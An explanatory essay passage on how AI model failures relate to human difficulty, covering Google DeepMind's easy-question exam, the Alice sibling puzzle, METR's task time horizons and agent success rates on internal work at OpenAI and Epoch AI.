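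Kelly and colleagues see these errors as part of AI's "jagged frontier", a phrase from 2023 that describes the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do but doesn't explain why it is uneven. A model with perfect difficulty concordance would have a smooth frontier, whereas a jagged one includes some very hard tasks, such as recent work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and excludes some trivial ones.

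### Choosing questions that models fail

The researchers started with social media posts in which people had shared models' elementary mistakes, then added public lists of failures and questions from elementary reasoning exams. From this pilot set of 500, they identified 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or doing simple sums, and wrote new questions for each skill.

Each new question had to depend on a single skill, be easy to explain, be solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and be absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The five were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

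Of the new questions, 321 met all these conditions, and the finished exam is built on 136 "seeds". According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each seed has three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, which brings the total to 544 questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

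*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions come with an image and the other 228 are text only. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

### Right once and right every time

The exam has three main scores. The ordinary score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct. The lenient score, family pass@4, counts the families that a model solves at least once in four attempts. The strict score, family pass<sup>4</sup>, counts a family only if the model answers all four of its questions correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in total.

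Suppose a model takes a tiny exam with two families and makes one mistake.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| Family B | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 3 of 4 right |

The model gets 31 of its 32 attempts right, so its pass@1 is 96.9%. It solves both families at least once, so its lenient score is 100%. Its strict score is 50%, because the one wrong answer makes it fail family B.

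On the real exam, the top five models got 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on the lenient score, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict score. Faisal gives strict scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models. With only 136 families, a strict score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points, so small differences between models mean little.

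Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The perfect lenient scores are only weak evidence for inconsistency. Even the model with a strict score of 18.6% solved nearly 99% of the families at least once. And if one success anywhere in a family is enough, as Faisal's description implies, a model could get a perfect lenient score while failing one version of a question every time.

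Comparing the strict score with the single-attempt score is more informative. The strict score requires sixteen correct answers, so it would be lower even if a model's mistakes were random. If every one of Astra's answers had the same 2.2% risk of being wrong, Astra would get through a family without a mistake only 70% of the time (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It did so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, the equivalent of about ten out of 136. Roughly 29% of its answers would be wrong in those ten families, and almost none in the others.

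Astra did better on easy questions than its strict score suggests, because it made practically no errors in most families. It nearly has the low-error region that GPT-4 lacked. But people also find the questions in the other families trivial, so a user who trusts Astra on everything that looks easy will trust it on those too.

### What the selection does to the scores

None of these scores estimates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only seeds that at least one model had already got wrong. Suppose someone writes 1,000 easy questions, and models never miss 950 of them but miss each of the other 50 on one attempt in ten. The overall error rate is 0.5%. The exam's rule keeps a question if it causes at least one error in twenty attempts (five models with four attempts each). Each of the 50 questions has an 88% chance of being kept (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>),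 so about 44 remain. The models' error rate on those is 10%, twenty times the rate on the original 1,000.

We can't correct the real scores for this without knowing how many candidate questions the researchers discarded because no model failed them. The distortion may be smaller than in the example, since one wrong answer in twenty was enough for a question to be included. A question that models miss only 1% of the time would have an 18% chance of qualifying. Some of the seeds were probably included by chance in this way, and they would be as easy for later models as any other question.

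The rule that a failure had to look absurd matters even more for difficulty concordance. Nearly all of the exam's failures are surprising, but only because the researchers left out the unsurprising ones. The exam shows that leading models still fail some questions that people find trivial, but it can't show what share of their failures are of this kind.

The screening may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five screening models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, a question that only OpenAI's models get wrong had fewer chances to be included than one that only Anthropic's models get wrong. This would favour OpenAI's models, which took the top two places on single attempts, though the effect could be small and they may simply be better at these tasks.

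Choosing questions this way is defensible, because a random sample of easy questions would mostly produce right answers from every model, and finding weaknesses would take many questions. To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below one in a thousand, you would need about 3,000 answers with no mistakes. The researchers wanted to find weak points and see whether new models still have them, so it made sense to look where models had failed before. The newest models weren't on the screening panel, so their errors show that some of the weaknesses found in earlier models persist.

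Comparing scores over time will also require care. Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and the winning entries should help shape later versions of the exam. Scores could then fall on a later version because its questions are harder for models, even if the models have improved.

### People miss easy questions too

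Kelly and colleagues describe the exam's tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower bar than "trivial" suggests. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed in the exam correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% correct. If that average covers the same seeds, about 50 of the 136 seeds each had a wrong answer from one of its four raters.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, higher than the average rater. The comparison is rough because the raters' figure is for the seeds and the models' figure is for all 544 questions. It also slightly favors the raters, because the exam excludes any question that two of them missed. Nobody seems to have tested people against the strict standard of sixteen right answers. They would probably do fairly well, because someone who has understood a question rarely gets a close variation wrong, but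 they might also get bored and careless.

The reviewers who picked the seeds judged how difficult the questions seemed, whereas the raters' answers measured how difficult they were in practice. The two may differ mostly because the raters rushed. Someone who miscounts the mugs in a photograph will usually see the mistake on a second look, and would still say the question was easy.

One question in *Humanity's First Exam* is how models' errors compare with human difficulty, but the exam's design limits what any such comparison could find. A seed's human score could only be three or four out of four, and with so few raters the difference might be one person's lapse of attention. All the questions are easy for people, so even a model whose errors closely followed human difficulty over the full range might show no pattern here. The Korean exam has the opposite weakness, with many hard questions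 but few that nearly every student got right.

SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning, shows how unreliable a human baseline can be. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Its human score of 83.7% comes from nine people without specialist knowledge. For a long time, every model scored well below this. The early reasoning model o1-preview got 41.7%, and the top model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 76.4%. Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, and by 8 September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). SimpleBench's statement that people do better than every model is therefore out of date.

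The human average is uncertain because it comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error is about five points either way, and the true margin is wider because some people are better at such questions than others. Claude Fable at 81.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% are both within that range, so we can't tell from the data which side of the human average either model is on. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should collect and report human baselines much more rigorously.

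People also get about one in six SimpleBench questions wrong, although the questions "are not especially difficult for humans to understand", according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Many are more like the bat-and-ball problem than like counting mugs. A model that gets one wrong may be making the same mistake a hurried person would, but we can't tell from the average score.

### Alice's brothers, trivial puzzles and the car wash

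Researchers were collecting failures on easy questions well before Google DeepMind's exam. One of the most thorough investigations, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), first appeared in 2024 and used a single question, the Alice in Wonderland problem: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

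The researchers made four versions of the problem by changing only its two numbers, which never went above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, though the numbers shouldn't matter to a model that understood the problem. The same thing happened when the researchers asked it to think carefully and when they told it to give only the answer.

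To check whether the models had trouble with a smaller part of the problem, the researchers also kept the first sentence and changed the final question. "How many siblings does Alice have?" tests addition, "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" tests family relations, and "How many girls are there in total?" has the same answer as the original problem. The models handled all of these, whatever the numbers. So they could count Alice among the girls but often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

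Reasoning models did better on average, but the performance of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely between versions of this problem or close relatives of it, such as one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. A person who found one version easy would have no reason to expect trouble with another, so these failures clearly violate difficulty concordance.

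*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known logic and mathematics puzzles that had been changed to make the answer obvious. Models that could solve the original puzzles often failed on the trivial versions because they reproduced reasoning that belonged to the original. In early 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a very short distance away. Several leading chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

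All of these examples become less useful as they become better known. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of this in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on versions of the Alice problem that were public before its release than on newer ones. They also trained a small Llama model on examples of the problem, and its accuracy went from zero to high. A 2026 model was very likely trained on both the Alice and car wash questions, with the right answers explained. If it gets them right, it may have become better at simple reasoning or may just have learned these two questions. The main advantage of an exam with 432 private questions is that models are less likely to have been trained on them.

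### Trouble with pictures

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model that can do advanced mathematics fails on questions like these. On Google DeepMind's exam, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. According to Rojas, these errors included mistakes about position, direction or a path through an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%).

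Images accompany 58% of the exam's questions, so we should expect them to cause many of the errors. But if all the visual errors came from questions with images, a question with an image was at least twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. The figure is probably more typical of weak models than of strong ones, because weak models make more mistakes and so contribute more of the wrong answers.

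Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because a reasoning trace consists of words. If the model misperceives the colours of the neon sign, it can reason about them at length and still use the wrong ones, whereas a person in doubt would look at the sign again. Consistent with this explanation, Grok 4 scored much lower on the Korean exam when it received the questions as images instead of text.

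Poor perception also helps explain why these failures surprise people. Seeing takes us so little effort that we hardly count it as part of a question's difficulty. When we call the neon sign question easy, we are mostly thinking about picking out some letters and naming their colours, but the hard part for a model may be seeing the sign.

Still, this can't explain the Alice problem or the car wash, which involve no pictures. It also leaves 27% of the exam's wrong answers unexplained.

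### Questions that look like other questions

The trivial versions of famous puzzles suggest a different cause. A model that has seen a puzzle many times may respond to the familiar wording and miss the change, as Claude Opus 4 did with the question that resembled the birthday paradox. The car wash question also fits this explanation. The usual advice for a very short distance is to walk rather than drive, and someone who has already recognised the question can easily miss the reason to drive this time.

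A small experiment shows how familiarity can reverse the usual order of difficulty. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to a sliding puzzle, each starting from a random arrangement. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles until the numbers are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. But when given a puzzle that was one move from the solution, it made a few pointless moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

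Easy puzzles are rare among random ones. Only about one arrangement in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so a million random puzzles would have a 72% chance of including none. Every solution in the training data passes through nearly solved positions, but those positions appear only after a long list of moves, never as the starting grid.

People learn in the other direction, from easy puzzles to hard ones, so the model's failures look absurd to us. Bhatia found that the model played almost perfectly where it had plenty of training data and badly where it had little. The frontier is therefore much less jagged if we arrange the puzzles by how common they were in training rather than by the number of moves they need. The same may be true of large models, but their users don't know what was common in the training data.

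The experiment used one model that learned a single puzzle and can't reason before it moves. Its result may not apply to large models, which learn from a huge variety of text that includes plenty of easy questions. The experiment shows that skill at hard problems doesn't guarantee skill at easy ones of the same type, but not that rare training examples caused any particular failure on Google DeepMind's exam.

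The Alice problem doesn't fit this explanation neatly either. All four versions have the same wording, so they resemble any familiar puzzle equally, yet a model could be right on one and wrong on another. Some combinations of numbers might be more familiar than others, but that would need separate evidence.

### Answers that change between runs

Models may be able to do all of these tasks and make occasional errors only because their output is partly random. The errors would then be variance rather than bias, in the terms of the earlier section on overthinking. The exam's strict score seems to support this explanation, since it penalises a model that gets a question right three times and wrong the fourth.

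But Astra's errors weren't spread fairly evenly over the questions, as random slips would be. Something about those ten or so families makes errors far more likely, though chance may still decide whether a particular attempt fails. The published scores fit a model that gets each of the four questions in a bad family wrong 29% of the time, but they also fit one that nearly always fails one of the four and gets the other three right.

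GPT-4's answers to the Alice problem are a clearer case. They looked erratic overall, but GPT-4 was almost always right on some versions and almost always wrong on others. Repeating a question it got wrong would have given the same wrong answer, whereas changing the numbers would have exposed the error at once. Results that look random can therefore be a consistent response to a detail that people consider irrelevant.

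For this reason, a slightly changed question is often a better check than a repeated one. Someone who needs a count of the mugs could crop or rotate the picture and ask again. If the counts differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the answer is probably right, though a model that always misses the same half-hidden mug would give the same wrong count both times.

The three explanations also differ in how easily a user could anticipate the errors. A user can see that a question depends on the details of an image, and could distrust the model on all such questions, however easy they look. That rule would have covered most of the errors on Google DeepMind's exam. It is harder to notice that a question resembles a well-known puzzle, because the user has to know the puzzle and guess that the model will confuse the two. A user could not have told from the wording of the Alice problem which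 pairs of numbers GPT-4 could handle.

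## Human completion time as a predictor of agent success

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* take people seconds. Companies also use the same models as agents, with software that lets them run code, open files and work through many steps without help. A single agent task can take a skilled person a day, so users want to know in advance how likely the agent is to finish it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, predicts this from one fact about the task, how long it takes a person.

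### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person at most 30 seconds, and the longest takes 30 hours.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
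| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so one very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

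Each agent then tried each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark that represented human performance.

### The curve behind a time horizon

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to success against the logarithm of human time. The formula can be written as:

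chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve. Success is 80% when (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup> is one quarter, so β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25), or about 0.81.

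| Human time | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually, from 90% on tasks that take people about nine minutes to 10% on tasks that take them 34 hours. This is far from the sharp boundary that strict concordance requires. The 50% horizon is not a safe limit, since GPT-5 fails a third of the time on one-hour tasks, which are well within it.

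Success rates also start to fall at shorter task lengths than they would if agents were equally likely to fail in every minute of human work, as the simplest account of compounding errors assumes. Under that assumption, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 25. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk would make them about three times shorter. So agents fail on short tasks more often than their results on long ones would predict, probably because some short tasks are difficult for reasons unrelated to length.

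The formula makes predicted success approach 100% as tasks get shorter, whether or not the agent behaves that way. For GPT-5, it predicts 99% success on 29-second tasks, but an agent that failed 2% of even the most trivial tasks would never reach 99% at any length. Kwa and colleagues say they had too few tasks to confidently measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%. The curve therefore can't establish that agents rarely fail on short tasks, which is what a user who trusts them with quick jobs most needs to know.

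The curve also doesn't identify which short tasks fail. A 98% success rate on one-minute tasks could mean that a model fails every such task one time in fifty, or that it fails one task in fifty every time. The second is probably closer to the truth, since Kwa and colleagues report that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives extreme examples of this mismatch. Some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics take people very little time but are hard for AI, and AI can quickly do other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

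### How much human time explains

When Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all their models, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks. On the Korean exam, the human error rate accounted for only 18% to 27%. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that time is a much better guide than error rates, or that agents follow human difficulty much more closely than models answering exam questions do.

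Most of the difference could come from the range of task lengths. The longest of METR's tasks takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost anything that made long tasks harder would produce a strong relationship over such a range. Tasks between ten minutes and three hours cover about a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale. If the tasks are evenly spread and the scatter around the line stays the same, time would explain only about 23% of the variation among them, down from 83% (the higher of the paper's two figures) and no better than for the Korean exam. The narrower range is the relevant one for a user choosing which of this afternoon's jobs to delegate, because it is already obvious that a three-second task is safer to delegate than a three-day one.

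A later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), suggests that human time is even less informative within part of the narrow range. It used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and replaced METR's straight-line relationship between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. The new model also predicted successes and failures better on data not used to fit it.

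For GPT-5, METR's formula predicts 97% success on two-minute tasks and 78% on half-hour tasks. If those tasks are about equally difficult for AI, at least one of the predictions is wrong, and a user gains little by preferring the shorter job. This flat stretch in difficulty also affects how we should interpret progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

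Other models' results provide information about an agent's likely success that human completion time does not. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models in which tasks they completed. Task length explains some of that correlation, but models evidently share other difficulties too. If last year's agents kept failing at a particular job, there is good reason to check this year's agent on it, even if the job takes a person five minutes.

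The researchers read 32 failed attempts by o1 and judged that it had abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of them, which doesn't look like a person running out of time. On the ARC puzzles, though, people tended to give up early. An older GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did that in only two.

### Whose time counts

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this with a small set of coding tasks from METR's software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

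Users mostly delegate work they know well, so their own completion times can overstate an agent's chance of success. A developer might be able to fix a bug in ten minutes, and GPT-5's curve gives a ten-minute task an 89% chance of success. But a contractor might need anything from 50 minutes to three hours for the same bug, which puts the chance between 69% and 44%. To use the curve properly, the developer would have to estimate how long the bug would take a competent stranger, which is harder than remembering how long the last one took.

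METR's task lengths also leave out people's failed attempts. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. A task that half of the professionals couldn't do may therefore have the same length as one that all of them finished. This means a time horizon doesn't reflect how often people fail. Comparing an agent's 50% success rate with that of an imagined professional who always succeeds is also unfair to the agent.

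*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a failed attempt that lasted hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's 50% horizon could then be anywhere from one hour to more than five, and its success rate on one-hour tasks anywhere from 50% to 79%.

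The growth rate of horizons is much more certain than their length. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that made every task look twice as long would double every horizon but would not change how fast they grow. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could distort the trend.

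Poor timings are a weakness of METR's method, but random errors in the human times also weaken the measured relationship with agents' success. Perfectly measured times might therefore predict agents' failures better than the published ones do.

Estimating human completion times instead of measuring them avoids the cost of paying professionals for thousands of hours, but it can undermine the comparison between people and models. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting these times from model performance, using a difficulty scale calibrated to known human times. The predictions could help describe a new benchmark, but using them as evidence on whether models fail where people struggle would be circular, because the method would assign long human times to tasks that models often fail.

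### Running out of long tasks

Horizons have grown quickly since the first paper, which estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as about five hours. *The scariest chart in AI*, from the newsletter Natural 20, reports an estimate of 14.5 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval reaching 98 hours. It puts the more recent doubling time at around four months.

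The interval is that wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the best agents to fail. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models failed few of its tasks.

The shallow slope of the curve makes this shortage worse, because it turns moderate uncertainty about an agent's success rate into large uncertainty about its horizon. Suppose an agent completes 20 of 31 tasks that each take a person ten hours. Its success rate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With a slope like GPT-5's, its 50% horizon would be 21 hours, but the margin of error would allow anything from 9 to 61 hours. For someone with a ten-hour task, the success rate is more useful than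 the horizon and is measured more precisely.

METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so METR has eased the shortage of long tasks by relying more on completion times that nobody has measured. It is difficult to see how METR could avoid this, because timing ten people on a month-long task would take most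 of a year of skilled work.

A longer horizon makes failures rarer but not necessarily more predictable. If GPT-5's horizon grew eightfold and β stayed the same, its predicted failure rate would fall at every task length, from 34% to 9% on one-hour tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on one-minute tasks. But doubling a task's length would still reduce the odds of success by the same proportion, and the curve would still not distinguish one short task from another.

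### Work that a program can't grade

A program graded every task in METR's original set, so the set excludes a lot of ordinary work. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to find information that the task didn't provide.

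The researchers answer the charge that their trend applies only to tidy tasks by pointing out that success was rising at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau. This is good evidence that agents are improving, but it is less help to a user deciding whether to trust an agent today, because two tasks that would each take a person an hour can still carry quite different risks.

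The November update added tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score the results. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

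Models are also improving at this kind of work. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

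The weakness plausibly comes from training. Reinforcement learning depends on checking answers quickly, so it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. If so, even among tasks that take people equally long, agents should do better on those whose results can be checked automatically. Grading a short argument presumably takes a person minutes, so completion time alone would suggest that an agent could do it easily.

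### Agents at work inside AI companies

Real assignments provide a harder test than any fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how the company's coding agents performed on its internal research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that the agents completed without human intervention, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. The last two columns below are a rough calculation from METR's formula, using the geometric midpoint of each group's time range.

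| Month in 2026 | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Agents failed more often on longer tasks in both months, so human completion time still had some predictive value on real work. By October they completed many more of the longer tasks, and their success rate had risen by a larger factor on these than on the shorter ones, which made the curve flatter. The implied 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon, the length of task that a fairly cautious user could delegate, stayed at about a quarter of an hour.

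This calculation extends a line from two groups of long tasks down to much shorter ones, so the 80% figures are fragile. Changes in what employees asked the agents to do could also have flattened the curve. Still, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Naam's published ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

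Naam's main claim is that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so an error in that conversion would change the ratios.

The gap may also exaggerate how unreliable agents are on real work. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, they correspond to the maintainers' times in METR's experiment, not the contractors', which were 5 to 18 times longer. That difference could account for much of the gap, but it wouldn't help a user who judges tasks by how long they would take someone who knows the code.

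Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among critics' objections, could matter just as much. People sometimes assign work that nobody could complete as described, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. If 15% of assignments were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would reduce the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, with no change in the agent's ability. A short 80% horizon on real work may therefore be due as much to flawed assignments as to the agent's limitations.

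Even after these allowances, some gap probably remains. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report in the same series, announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with an October success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because agents that can complete some long tasks under human direction may still be unreliable on typical ones. A reader who saw only the September announcement could easily overestimate that reliability.

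The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller test on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), written for *Epoch Automation Reports*, gave models jobs that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards the staff apply to each other. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the standard for an employee.

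A score of 65% here does not mean a 65% chance of success. A research plan that meets two-thirds of its requirements may save a colleague an hour or have to be thrown away, depending on which third is missing. METR's method would count it as a failure if the pass mark were an employee's standard. So agents can be useful on this work and still fail almost every time by an all-or-nothing measure. The tasks also come from a single organisation, whose staff study AI, and other offices might have more routine work or lower standards.

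### Kind of work and length of work

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough comparison between task length and task type. Its agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) highlights the same contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

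The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 3.8 for monitoring and 0.33 for inference code, an elevenfold difference. In October, the odds fell by a factor of only 1.6 from the 2–4 hour group to the 4–8 hour group. At that rate, a task would have to be almost 40 times as long for the odds to fall elevenfold, or 20 times as long with GPT-5's steeper curve. If the two kinds of task were of similar length, knowing the kind of task helped predict success as much as knowing whether it would take ten minutes or several hours.

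The two kinds of work may well have differed in task length. If monitoring tasks were shorter on average, that would explain part of the contrast. Both kinds were also presumably near the extremes, since news reports tend to feature the highest and lowest figures. Two kinds of work chosen at random would probably differ less.

An engineer might still have predicted the contrast, because watching a training run mostly requires patience and knowing what normal looks like, while inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and few people write it well. If so, the engineer's sense of how much expertise a job needs was a better guide to the agent's success than the number of hours it would take. A company that already logs its agents' work could easily test this. Before each task, employees could write down how long it would take them, how hard it seems and how likely they think the agent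 is to succeed, and the company could compare all three with the results.

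## What users can learn from a visible reasoning trace

Engineers can guess which jobs suit an agent because they have done similar jobs themselves, but most people who use a chatbot know only how well it has answered their past questions. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judge where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. This could happen if people who have watched a model solve hard problems trust it with everything that looks easier, since they would trust a weak model with less.

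The models of that time answered without extended reasoning. Many current models show some of their reasoning, so a user who couldn't have predicted an error from the question might still notice a sign of it in the trace, such as unusual length, repeated doubts or an incorrect step.

### A warning before the question or with the answer

Users see a reasoning trace only after giving the model a task, so it may help them decide whether to check the answer but not whether to use the model in the first place. This matters most when checking is slow. A user can reject a wrong anagram in seconds, but someone who has to verify a long legal argument line by line might have done better to write it themselves.

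*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the two kinds of warning by asking models how likely they were to be right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave one estimate after seeing only the question and another after seeing their own worked answer. The table shows how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, again as an AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
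|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

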